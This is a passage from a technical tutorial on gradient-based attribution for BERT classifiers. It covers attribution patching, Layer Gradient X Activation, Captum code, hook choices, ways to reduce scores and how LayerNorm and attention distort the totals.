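which is 4. The gradient is 4 for $h_1$ and −4 for $h_2$, so the scores are 8 and −4. Setting $h_2$ to zero raises $z$ to 8, as its score predicts. But setting $h_1$ to zero lowers $z$ only to 0, a fall of 4, which is half of what its score predicts. The estimate extends the slope at $h_1 = 2$ all the way down to zero, while the real function goes flat below $h_1 = 1$. The two scores still sum to the output, because this function is homogeneous of degree one. A layer's scores can therefore satisfy conservation while one of them is wrong by a factor of two about the effect of removing its unit.

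BERT raises a further problem, because no sentence produces a zero hidden state. Each $h^l_i$ is the output of a LayerNorm, so it equals $\gamma \odot u + \beta$ for some vector $u$ with mean 0, variance 1, and therefore length about $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. For $h^l_i$ to be zero, every entry $u_d$ would have to equal $-\beta_d/\gamma_d$, so the vector with those entries would need to have mean 0 and exactly the right length. We have no reason to expect a trained model's weights to satisfy this.

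As with a zero embedding, the token still takes part in the next layer, where biases give its position a key and a value. The residual connection adds nothing at position $i$, so the next LayerNorm receives only the output of attention and rescales it to the usual size. The resulting vector comes largely from what attention collected across the sentence, which can include information about the word at position $i$ if earlier layers had already copied it to other positions.

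Kramár and colleagues leave zero-ablation out of their main definition because it uses activations that never occur. Nanda raises the same concern in *Attribution Patching*, warning that an intervention may lower performance simply because it puts the model in a state unlike any it has been in before.

### Replacing zero with another reference

The remedy is the same as for embeddings. Choose a reference $r_i$ for each hidden state, and multiply the gradient by the difference from it:

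$$(h^l_i - r_i) \cdot g^l_i .$$

This formula estimates how far the logit would fall if $r_i$ replaced $h^l_i$. With $r_i = 0$, it equals the sum of the Layer Gradient X Activation scores. The reference $r_i$ can also be the average hidden state over many texts, or the hidden state from a second text that differs from the first in one detail. When it comes from a second text, the formula is called attribution patching.

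Suppose the two texts are "The film did not empower us." and "The film did indeed empower us.", and that both have ten tokens. After the embedding step, only the vectors at position 5 differ, so every other position has a score of exactly zero. By layer 6, attention has spread the difference, and the hidden state at "film" may also differ between the two sentences. The score at "film" then estimates how much of the change in the logit passes through that position at that layer. The subtraction removes whatever the sentences have in common at a position, which would stay in the score with a zero reference.

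Nanda devised attribution patching as a fast substitute for activation patching. In activation patching, one runs the model on one text, replaces a single activation with its value from another text, and measures the change in the output. This takes a forward pass for every activation tested, whereas attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all of them together. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster when testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token text in GPT-2 XL, a text-generating model with 48 layers.

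Activations can be replaced in either direction, and the results can differ. Nanda mainly inserts activations from a "clean" text, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, into a run on a "corrupted" text, and takes the gradient on the corrupted text. This estimates whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the clean text and estimate the damage from replacing its activations. Layer Gradient X Activation matches their version, with zeros in place of the corrupted text's activations. For example, if either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one recovers the output, but damaging one doesn't change it.

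In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy apply the same approximation to the connections between components. They remove the connections with the smallest estimated effects and report that this finds the parts of a model responsible for a task better than earlier automated methods did. GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 such connections, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026), so testing each one separately is slow even in a small model.

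### Agreement with real interventions

Activation patching measures the effect directly, so we can use it to check the estimate. Nanda did this on GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The estimate agreed well with patching for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, but poorly for the first feed-forward block and the residual stream (the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output).

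The failure on GPT-2's residual stream matters for Layer Gradient X Activation because the residual stream is GPT-2's nearest counterpart to a BERT hidden state. Nanda attributes the failure to the size of the change. Swapping one head's output changes the vector at a position only slightly, whereas swapping the residual stream changes all of it. LayerNorm adds to the problem because, as *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) points out, its derivative is zero when the change runs along the direction of the input vector. Going from a hidden state to zero is such a change, but the cancellation is only partial in BERT because the attention output is added to the hidden state before the next LayerNorm.

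Kramár and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked neurons or parts of attention heads by estimated effect, checked them in that order with real patching, and counted the passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than any alternative they tried, except their own improved version of it. It was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated texts than on carefully matched ones. They tested the order of the estimates but not their size, and they advise real patching for whole layers, where they are less sure of the approximation.

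Kramár and colleagues also found two ways in which the estimate can be far too small for an important component. When one token receives nearly all of a head's attention, the softmax is saturated and its gradient is close to zero, even if a different query or key would redirect the attention entirely. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the computation that follows. The estimate can also fail when a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later layers are both large but have opposite signs. A small relative error in one effect can then make their estimated sum almost zero when the true sum is not. To fix this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

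Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error by taking the five components with the largest true effects and dividing their mean error by the range of true effects. The result was between 7 and 69 per cent across 14 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2, one head had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by its estimated effect, which was 4.4 times too small.

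To find the cause, they extended the Taylor expansion by one term. If $\delta$ is the change in an activation, the error of the first-order estimate is

$$\tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta + \text{a remainder},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. For the earlier function $3x^2$ at $x = 2$, the first-order estimate of setting $x$ to zero is a fall of 24. The second derivative is 6 and $\delta$ is −2, so the extra term is +12 and the corrected fall is 12, which is exact. In real models, the curvature that matters comes from the whole network above the component. Zhang and Wang found it to be 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction that knew only about GELU's shape would therefore be of little use.

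| Model and task | First-order estimate | With second-order term | Second-order, in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, larger number | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

These errors, all reported by Zhang and Wang, show that curvature explains much of the problem on some tasks and little on others. For Pythia on indirect objects, a single correction overshoots badly, and only smaller steps fix this. On factual recall, nothing helps much. Averaging the gradient at ten points along the change reduced Pythia's error only to 63.9 per cent, even though that average gives the true effect if the points are close enough. Ten points may have been too few, or something besides curvature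 may contribute to the measured error.

Zhang and Wang also tried zero as the replacement value, which is the case closest to Layer Gradient X Activation. Adding the second-order term reduced the error by roughly 78 to 90 per cent on most of their models, much as it did for other replacements. They suggest using the ratio of this term to the first-order estimate to flag estimates that may be unreliable. In one test on Pythia, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the components whose error exceeded half the true effect, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had such an error. The check also takes a fair amount of computation, since each component needs its own second-order calculation, while actually patching that component takes one forward pass.

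Averaging scores over many texts doesn't necessarily remove the errors. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that errors on a single text often share a sign, and that a component with a large error on one text tends to have a similar error on others. In an illustration on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. To correct the estimates, they measured a sample of components exactly, then shifted the remaining estimates by the median error in the sample. On Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26 per cent less error than using the same running time to measure only the components with the largest estimates. A related correction for averages over many texts reduced their error by 75 to 79 per cent on factual completion. On another task it increased one model's error by 52 per cent, so errors measured on some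 texts don't always predict errors on others.

It is still unclear how well the estimate works for whole hidden states. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that, at the model's readout, an estimate that uses the gradient halfway between the old and new states comes close to the true effect. The halfway gradient gives the exact change in $3x^2$. When $x$ falls from 2 to 0, the gradient at $x = 1$ is 6, which predicts the fall of 12. An ordinary estimate uses the gradient at the starting point and is not exact for this function. At worst, the estimate is almost uninformative. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines models that produce actions from images and instructions, and in one of them the estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.09. For one kind of change to the input, the estimate predicted the largest positive effect, but the measured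 effect was negative.

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that generate text, and most of it concerns parts smaller than a hidden state. It supports using the scores to choose which hidden states to test more than reading them as effect sizes. Testing a short sentence takes little compute, since zeroing each of ten hidden states at one layer takes ten forward passes. A 512-token document needs 6,144 passes to cover all twelve layers, so computing the scores with a single backward pass takes considerably less compute.

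A component with a small measured effect may still be active. Nanda describes "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small, which change what they attend to when another head fails. Real patching can show no effect for such a head because the changes cancel over the full replacement, while the gradient shows that the head responds.

### Other scores for the same layer

Captum includes several more methods that score a hidden layer. They combine the same two ingredients, activations and gradients, in different ways.

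Layer activation is $h^l_{i,d}$ and requires no backward pass. It is the same for every class, so it doesn't show whether a word supports "negative" or counts against it. The layer gradient $g^l_{i,d}$ depends on the class but, as with saliency on the input, doesn't account for how active the unit is.

Grad-CAM, which comes from image classification, averages the gradient over positions before multiplying. For token $i$, its score is

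$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_d \bar g_d\, h^l_{i,d}\Big), \qquad \bar g_d = \frac1n \sum_j g^l_{j,d} .$$

In a convolutional network, each channel detects the same pattern everywhere in the image, so one weight per channel makes sense. In BERT, averaging the gradient over positions can assign credit to hidden states that have no effect. At layer 12, only the [CLS] hidden state goes on to the classifier, so the gradient and the Layer Gradient X Activation scores are zero at every other position. Grad-CAM applies the averaged gradient to all positions, so "film" can get a positive score for a vector that the classifier never uses. Grad-CAM also sets negative scores to zero, which removes all evidence against the class. Captum's Grad-CAM implementation expects the channels in the second dimension of the layer's output, but in BERT that dimension usually holds the tokens.

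Layer Integrated Gradients is Integrated Gradients applied to $F_l$, with a reference $r$ for the hidden states:

$$(h^l_{i,d} - r_{i,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_l}{\partial h^l_{i,d}}\big(r + \alpha(h^l - r)\big)\, d\alpha .$$

In Captum, $r$ consists of the hidden states the model computes for a reference input, such as a row of padding tokens. The scores sum to $F_l(h^l) - F_l(r)$. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, apply this method to every layer of BERT, summing the 768 scores at each position and then combining the result with attention gradients. They approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$. With $m = 1$, the only point is $h^l$, and the formula becomes attribution patching, or Layer Gradient X Activation if $r$ is zero.

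Conductance follows a different path. It moves the model's input in a straight line from a reference $x'$ to $x$ and lets the hidden units change however the lower layers make them change. If $h_j(\alpha)$ is the value of hidden unit $j$ at the point $\alpha$ of that path, its conductance is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_l}{\partial h_j}\, \frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

These scores also sum to the change in the output. An advantage over Layer Integrated Gradients is that the lower layers produce every hidden state on the path, although from blended embeddings that match no text. Captum also offers internal influence, which averages the layer's gradient along the input path without multiplying by the change in activation.

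The nonlinear two-unit example shows how much the path can matter. Suppose the units come from a single input $x$ moving from 0 to 1, with $h_1 = \max(0, 4x - 2)$ and $h_2 = \min(1, 2x)$. At $x = 1$ they have the same values as before, 2 and 1. In the first half of the path, only $h_2$ changes and the gradient is zero, so the conductance of $h_2$ is 0. In the second half, $h_1$ rises from 0 to 2 and the output grows with it once $h_1$ passes 1, so the conductance of $h_1$ is 4.

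| Method | Scores of $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Passes for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Layer activation | 2, 1 | 1 forward |
| Layer gradient | 4, −4 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Layer Gradient X Activation | 8, −4 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Attribution patching, reference (1.5, 1) | 2, 0 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM, both units at one position | 4 for the position | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Layer Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 8, −4 | about 50 of each |
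| Conductance | 4, 0 | about 50 of each |
| Real zeroing | 4, −4 | 1 forward per unit, plus 1 |

Attribution patching is exact here because moving $h_1$ from 2 to 1.5 doesn't reach the flat part of the function. Layer Integrated Gradients uses many more passes than Layer Gradient X Activation but gives $h_1$ the same score of 8. Its straight path to zero scales both units down together, so $h_1$ stays above $h_2$ and the gradient never changes. To reproduce the effect of zeroing $h_1$ alone, the path would have to move only $h_1$. The average gradient along that path is 2, which gives the correct score of 4.

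Layer Integrated Gradients needs a new path for each layer, so covering all twelve layers of BERT takes about 600 partial forward passes and 600 partial backward passes. The path for conductance starts at the input, so in principle the same 50 runs can be used for every layer.

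## Computing the scores and reducing them to one number per token

Either method takes one forward pass, one backward pass and one multiplication, and needs only a few lines of PyTorch. It is harder to decide where in the network to read the vectors, how to turn 768 products into one score per token, and which output to explain, and these choices change the result.

### Loading the classifier

The latest release of Captum, Kokhlikyan and colleagues' library, is version 0.9.0, from April 2026. It requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later, according to PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) list version 5.22.2 of Transformers, the library that contains Hugging Face's BERT, as a patch from 6 November 2026. Published examples often use much older versions. Captum's second BERT tutorial, for example, uses Transformers 4.3.0. Version 5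 changed tokenization and removed many deprecated features, according to its release notes, *pypi transformers 5.0.0*, so code from the tutorial may need small repairs.

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoTokenizer, AutoModelForSequenceClassification
from captum.attr import InputXGradient, LayerGradientXActivation

path = "path/to/sentiment-model"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(path)
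model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(path)
model.eval()

enc = tokenizer("The film did not empower us.", return_tensors="pt")
ids, mask = enc["input_ids"], enc["attention_mask"]       # each 1 x 10
with torch.no_grad():
    k = model(input_ids=ids, attention_mask=mask).logits.argmax().item()
```

The path stands for any BERT model fine-tuned to sort reviews into two classes, and `k` is the index of the predicted class. In the attention mask, 1 marks a real token and 0 marks padding.

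Calling `eval` puts the model in evaluation mode, which turns off dropout. During training, dropout sets random entries of the vectors to zero, so leaving it on would make the scores differ from run to run. Dropout can come back on unnoticed, as it does in a notebook by Potts (2022) for the Stanford course CS224u. After computing each text's attribution scores, the notebook calls a function that predicts probabilities. This function switches the model to evaluation mode and, when it finishes, to training mode, so dropout is off when the notebook scores the first text and on when it scores the others.

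### Input X Gradient from word embeddings

In plain PyTorch, the computation takes four lines:

```python
w = model.get_input_embeddings()(ids).detach().requires_grad_()  # 1 x 10 x 768
z = model(inputs_embeds=w, attention_mask=mask).logits           # 1 x 2
g, = torch.autograd.grad(z[0, k], w)                             # 1 x 10 x 768
phi = (w * g).detach()                                           # 1 x 10 x 768
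```

The first line looks up the word embeddings and makes them a tensor for which PyTorch will compute a gradient. The forward pass follows, then the backward pass from the chosen logit, then the product. Captum's version does the same:

```python
def from_embeddings(w, mask):
    return model(inputs_embeds=w, attention_mask=mask).logits

ixg = InputXGradient(from_embeddings)
phi = ixg.attribute(w, target=k, additional_forward_args=(mask,)).detach()
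```

Token ids have no gradient, so the forward function for Captum's `InputXGradient` has to take embeddings and pass them to the model as `inputs_embeds`. Other inputs that the model needs but that should not be scored, such as the mask, go in `additional_forward_args`. For a batch of texts, `target` can be one class for all of them or a list with one class per text.

`inputs_embeds` should contain only word embeddings. SemanticDiff's *Add inputs_embeds param to ModernBertModel*, a commit note on a newer relative of BERT, explains that embeddings passed this way should still go through LayerNorm and dropout, as they do in BERT. Passing in the output of the whole embedding module would add the position and segment embeddings twice and normalise twice. Other implementations may differ. A code review on GitHub describes a bug in another BERT implementation, which ignored position and segment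 embeddings whenever it received word embeddings directly. An easy test is to compute the logits once from the ids and once from the embeddings, and check that they agree.

### Layer Gradient X Activation from token ids

The layer method takes token ids as usual, because it differentiates with respect to a vector inside the network:

```python
def from_ids(ids, mask):
    return model(input_ids=ids, attention_mask=mask).logits

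lga = LayerGradientXActivation(from_ids, model.bert.embeddings.word_embeddings)
phi = lga.attribute(ids, target=k, additional_forward_args=(mask,)).detach()
```

Captum attaches a function called a hook to the chosen module, and PyTorch runs the hook whenever the module runs. The hook saves the module's output, and Captum multiplies that output by the gradient of the logit with respect to it. Here the module is the word embedding table, so `phi` again has shape 1 × 10 × 768 and should equal the Input X Gradient result up to rounding error.

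By default, Captum's `LayerGradientXActivation` scores the module's output. Passing `attribute_to_layer_input=True` to `attribute` makes it score the module's input instead, which can't work on the word embedding table because the input there is token ids. Creating the object with `multiply_by_inputs=False` makes it return the gradient alone. `InputXGradient` has no such option, so the simplest way to get the signed gradient at the word embeddings from Captum is to use `LayerGradientXActivation` on the embedding table with this setting.

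Captum's layer method also accepts a list of modules and returns a list of results in the same order:

```python
layers = [model.bert.embeddings, *model.bert.encoder.layer]
lga = LayerGradientXActivation(from_ids, layers)
phis = lga.attribute(ids, target=k, additional_forward_args=(mask,))
# 13 tensors, each 1 x 10 x 768
```

If a module returns several tensors, such as hidden states and attention weights, its entry in the list is a tuple with scores for each tensor.

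TextAttack's *Explain Attacking BERT models using CAptum*, a notebook on a BERT news classifier, passes the ids, the segment ids and the mask to the model by position. This is risky because segment ids and masks are both arrays of 0s and 1s with the same shape. If their order doesn't match the model's definition, the code still runs without an error, but the model uses the segment ids as the mask. Passing them by name avoids this.

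### Hook points around the embeddings

There are three places near the bottom of BERT where one might read "the embedding" of a token, and they give different scores.

| Vector | Module to hook | Side of the module |
|---|---|---|
| Word embedding $w_i$ | `bert.embeddings.word_embeddings` | output |
| Embedding sum $e_i$ | `bert.embeddings.LayerNorm` | input |
| Normalised embedding $h^0_i$ | `bert.embeddings` | output |
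| Hidden state $h^l_i$ | `bert.encoder.layer[l-1]` | output |

The last row is for comparison. Python counts from zero, so layer 1 has index 0. The names depend on the model class. For example, they begin with `roberta` in Potts's notebook, which uses RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT.

The word embedding and the embedding sum have the same gradient $g_i$, so adding up the 768 products for the embedding sum gives

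$$e_i \cdot g_i = w_i \cdot g_i + p_i \cdot g_i + s_i \cdot g_i .$$

Suppose the three terms on the right are 0.5, −0.8 and 0.1. A hook on the word embedding gives the token a score of 0.5, while a hook on the embedding sum gives −0.2, so the choice of hook determines whether the token counts for or against the class. The word embedding is the natural choice for questions about which word stands at a position, since $p_i$ would be the same for any word there. The score at $h^0_i$ differs from both of these because LayerNorm changes the vector and the gradient.

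Published work often leaves the hook point unclear. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the gradient by what it calls the input embeddings of BERT. It numbers these as layer 0, which suggests $h^0_i$, but "input embeddings" could equally mean $w_i$ or $e_i$. TextAttack's notebook hooks `bert.embeddings` and so scores $h^0_i$. The name "gradient times input" doesn't specify the vector, so anyone trying to reproduce a result has to find out which one the researchers used.

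### From 768 products to one score

Both methods produce a vector $\phi_i$ of 768 products for each token. The common ways to reduce it to a token score are the signed sum, the mean, the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). In PyTorch they are `phi.sum(-1)`, `phi.mean(-1)`, `phi.abs().sum(-1)` and `phi.norm(dim=-1)`, and each returns a tensor of shape 1 × 10.

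They can rank the importance of two tokens differently. For example, tokens A and B might both have the activation (1, 1), with a gradient of (2, −2) at A and (1, 0.5) at B.

| Reduction | Formula | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | $\sum_d \phi_{i,d}$ | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mean | $\frac1D \sum_d \phi_{i,d}$ | 0 | 0.75 |
| L1 norm | $\sum_d \lvert\phi_{i,d}\rvert$ | 4 | 1.5 |
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_d \phi_{i,d}^2}$ | 2.83 | 1.12 |

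The signed sum and the mean rank B first, and the norms rank A first. The mean is the signed sum divided by the number of dimensions $D$, so the two always give the same ranking and the same signs. A test that uses only the ranking of tokens therefore gives the same result for both.

To see what each reduction measures, suppose that every entry of the activation changes by its own small fraction, from $h_d$ to $(1 + \varepsilon_d)\, h_d$. The linear approximation gives a change in the logit of

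$$\Delta z \approx \sum_d \varepsilon_d\, \phi_{i,d} .$$

If all the entries shrink together by 1 per cent, the logit falls by 1 per cent of the signed sum. Extending this to 100 per cent gives the earlier estimate of the effect of setting the vector to zero. If the entries change by random, independent fractions with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of $\Delta z$ is $\sigma$ times the L2 norm. If each entry can change by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ in either direction, the largest possible $\Delta z$ is $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm. The norms measure how sensitive the logit is when the dimensions change separately. They don't measure the token's contribution relative to zero or show whether the token supports the class.

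When the 768 products are summed, positive and negative terms can largely cancel. If every product had size 1 and a random sign, the L1 norm would be 768 and the L2 norm 27.7, while the signed sum would typically be within about 28 of zero. Because the signed sum can be small relative to the total size of its terms, small changes in the gradient may change its sign. The norms are steadier in this respect because their terms can't cancel.

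There is also a mathematical reason to prefer the signed sum. The coordinates in which a network stores a vector are partly a matter of convention. Take any invertible matrix $M$, store $h' = Mh$ instead of $h$, and let the rest of the network begin by multiplying by $M^{-1}$. Every output stays the same. By the chain rule, the new gradient is $g' = (M^{-1})^\top g$, so

$$h' \cdot g' = (Mh)^\top (M^{-1})^\top g = h^\top \big(M^{-1} M\big)^\top g = h \cdot g .$$

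An invertible linear change of basis can change the norms but not the signed sum. For token A, rotating the coordinates so that the first axis runs along (1, 1) and the second along (1, −1) turns the activation into (1.41, 0) and the gradient into (0, 2.83). Both products are then zero, and the L2 norm falls from 2.83 to 0. Adding nine times the first coordinate to the second instead gives an activation of (1, 10) and a gradient of (20, −2), so the products are 20 and −20 and the L2 norm is 28.3. The signed sum is 0 in all three bases.

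BERT's coordinates aren't arbitrary, since LayerNorm averages over them and scales each one separately, so one couldn't rotate the hidden states without adapting LayerNorm too. But this isn't a reason to keep opposite contributions from two dimensions from cancelling, especially as the linear maps for queries, keys and values mix all the dimensions in the next step.

Researchers reduce the scores in different ways, sometimes within a single study. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared the mean with the L2 norm in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, using classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found that the choice can greatly affect how faithful a method appears.

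| Source | Attribution method | Reduction | Output explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denil and colleagues | Gradient times input | Absolute value of signed sum | Loss with inverted prediction |
| Captum's tutorial | Layer conductance | Signed sum | Highest start or end logit |
| Potts | Layer Integrated Gradients | Signed sum | Logit of the true class |
| TextAttack | Layer Integrated Gradients | Signed sum | Logit of the true class |
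| Modarressi and colleagues | Gradient times input | L2 norm | Score of the true class |
| Zaman and Belinkov | Input X Gradient and others | Mean, L2 norm | Top score, loss |

The L1 norm is most familiar from saliency. Zaman and Belinkov note that saliency already takes the absolute values of the gradient, so its mean over the dimensions is the gradient's L1 norm divided by the number of dimensions.

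### Choosing the output to explain

The last column of the table varies as much as the reductions do. One choice is whether to compute scores for the predicted class or the true class, which differ only when the model is wrong. In that case, scores for the predicted class concern what led to the mistake, while scores for the true class concern what supported the correct answer. Either may be useful, but averaging scores for the true class over a test set mixes explanations of predictions with explanations of classes that the model did not predict.

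Another choice is between the logit and the probability. Consider first a classifier with one logit $z$ and the probability $p = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla p = p\,(1 - p)\, \nabla z .$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive and the same for every token in a text, so both targets give the same signs and rankings within that text, whatever the reduction. The factor varies between texts, which affects comparisons across them. It is 0.25 at $z = 0$ and about 0.0066 at $z = 5$, so if two texts with these logits have the same logit scores, the text at $z = 5$, which the model classifies more confidently, gets probability scores about 38 times smaller.

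With several classes, softmax brings in the other logits. Differentiating $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_c e^{z_c}$ gives

$$\nabla p_k = p_k \Big( \nabla z_k - \sum_c p_c\, \nabla z_c \Big).$$

A token's score for the probability of class $k$ depends on how far its signed sum for that class's logit is above the probability-weighted average of its signed sums for all the classes. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a token's signed sums for their logits are 1, 2 and 0. The weighted average is 1.2, so the token's score for the first probability is 0.6 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.12. This score is negative, even though the token raises the first logit, because it raises the second logit more.

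This already happens with two classes if the model has two logits, as in the example classifier. The formula then reduces to $p_1 p_2 (\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2)$, so the ranking is the same as for the difference between the logits. That difference is often the better target for explaining why the model chose "negative" over "positive", because anything that raises both logits equally doesn't affect the choice. In Captum, the forward function can return `z[:, k] - z[:, j]`, where `j` is the index of the other class. This gives one number per text, so `attribute` needs no `target`. The signed sums for this target are the signed sums for one logit minus those for the other, but the norms can't be obtained by subtraction.

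Zaman and Belinkov also explain the loss. The standard loss is $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$, and its gradient is $-\nabla p_y / p_y$. For a given text, the norms therefore rank tokens in the same order as for the probability of the correct class. The signed sums have the opposite sign, because a word that supports the correct class lowers the loss. Explaining the loss requires the correct label, which is usually missing when a classifier is in use.

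Each of these targets is a single number, so one backward pass is enough. Modarressi and colleagues also computed gradient times input scores between the hidden vectors of successive layers, where the target is a vector. This took about two hours for 256 sentences on their graphics card.

### Words, special tokens and padding

Readers will usually want one score for "empower" rather than one for em and another for ##power. With the signed sum, the pieces can simply be added. To first order, the total estimates the effect of setting both vectors to zero. Hugging Face's fast tokenizers record which word each token comes from:

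```python
scores = phi.sum(dim=-1)[0].tolist()          # 10 numbers
words = {}
for s, j in zip(scores, enc.word_ids()):
    if j is not None:                         # skips [CLS] and the separator
        words[j] = words.get(j, 0.0) + s      # 7 entries at the end
```

The seven entries are the six words and the full stop. Averaging the pieces instead would halve the score of "empower" and change its rank relative to words that the tokenizer leaves whole. L1 norms of pieces can be added as well. For the L2 norm, the consistent rule is to treat the two pieces as one vector of 1,536 products, so pieces with norms 3 and 4 give $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, not 7. Both norms favor words with many pieces, because an extra piece can only raise a word's score.

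The same problem comes up between languages. Zaman and Belinkov compare the scores for an English sentence with the scores for its translation. Where the English "8pm" corresponds to the German "20 Uhr", they add the scores of "20" and "Uhr". They do this for L2 norms as well as means, which favours phrases that take more words in the translation.

[CLS] and the separator get scores too, although they aren't words of the text. It seems best to leave them out of a list of important words but report their scores separately, because omitting those scores changes the total. Zaman and Belinkov's reference for Integrated Gradients, like the one in Captum's tutorial, keeps [CLS] and the separators. These tokens therefore have the same word embeddings in the input and the reference, so Integrated Gradients at the word embeddings must give them scores of exactly zero. Input X Gradient compares them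 with a zero vector and generally gives them nonzero scores. A ranking that includes special tokens would count this difference as a disagreement between the methods.

The tokenizer adds padding tokens to the shorter texts in a batch. If the mask is correct, attention gives these tokens no weight and they cannot affect [CLS], so their gradients and scores are zero at every layer. A nonzero score on padding is a sign of a missing or wrong mask, which also makes the real words' scores wrong. The helper function in Captum's tutorial produces a mask of ones, which is correct for a single text but not for a padded batch. Hugging Face recommends padding on the right. Padding on the left would move the words to later positions and change their position embeddings.

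### Scaling scores for display

Visualisations usually scale the scores, then colour each token green for a positive score or red for a negative one. Captum's tutorial divides each token's score by the L2 norm of all the token scores in the text. This keeps signs and rankings but removes the overall size. Scores of 0.01 and 0.02 then look the same as scores of 1 and 2, so two words can appear to have decided the logit when the text's words barely affect it.

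TextAttack's notebook uses the same formula on two texts at once and takes the norm over both, so the colours in each text depend on the other text's scores. `scores.norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)` computes a separate norm for each text. Potts's notebook subtracts the mean of the token scores before dividing, which can change signs. For instance, scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 become −0.3, −0.2 and 0.5 before the division, so two words that supported the class appear in red. Subtracting the mean also gives padding tokens a colour, because their scores are no longer zero.

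Colours near zero are easy to misread even without such a shift. With Input X Gradient and Layer Gradient X Activation, a saturated feature can determine the output and still get a score of zero, and the products at a token can cancel, as they do at token A. The statement on PyPI's page that a score of zero means the feature made no contribution is therefore too strong for these two methods. Printing the logit and the unscaled scores next to the colours at least lets a reader see how much of the output the coloured words could account for.

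## How LayerNorm and attention distort the scores

BERT's unscaled token scores usually don't add up to the logit. At the embedding sum, they add up to almost exactly zero, whatever the sentence or the logit. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) explains why by following the sum of the Input X Gradient scores backwards through a Transformer, one component at a time. Two components change the sum a great deal. LayerNorm removes nearly all of it, and attention counts some contributions twice.

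### The sum at a single step

Take any step in the network, with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$, and write $R(x_i) = x_i\, \partial f/\partial x_i$ and $R(y_j) = y_j\, \partial f/\partial y_j$ for their scores. The chain rule gives $\partial f/\partial x_i$ as a sum over the outputs. Multiplying that sum by $x_i$ and writing each $\partial f/\partial y_j$ as $R(y_j)/y_j$ gives

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \rho_{ij}\, R(y_j), \qquad \rho_{ij} = \frac{x_i}{y_j} \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i},$$

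where 0/0 counts as 0. This is Input X Gradient in the form of layer-wise relevance propagation, with a rule for dividing the score of each output among the inputs. To see whether the step conserves the total, add up both sides over $i$:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \sum_j \Big[ \frac{1}{y_j} \sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} \Big] R(y_j) .$$

The step conserves the sum if the bracket equals 1 for every output. By Euler's theorem, the bracket equals $k$ when $y_j$ is homogeneous of degree $k$. For common steps that are homogeneous, the degree therefore gives the effect on the sum.

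| Step | Degree | Sum of scores below the step |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map without bias | 1 | Same as above it |
| Residual addition | 1 | Same as above it |
| ReLU | 1 | Same as above it |
| Product of two computed numbers | 2 | Twice as large |
| LayerNorm with $\varepsilon = 0$, no learned shift | 0 | Zero |

### LayerNorm removes the sum

For LayerNorm without its learned scale and shift, Ali and colleagues prove that

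$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \Big(1 - \frac{v}{\varepsilon + v}\Big) \sum_i R(y_i) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + v} \sum_i R(y_i),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the input. In BERT $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-12}$. Even if the variance were as small as 0.001, only a billionth of the sum would remain, which is less than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

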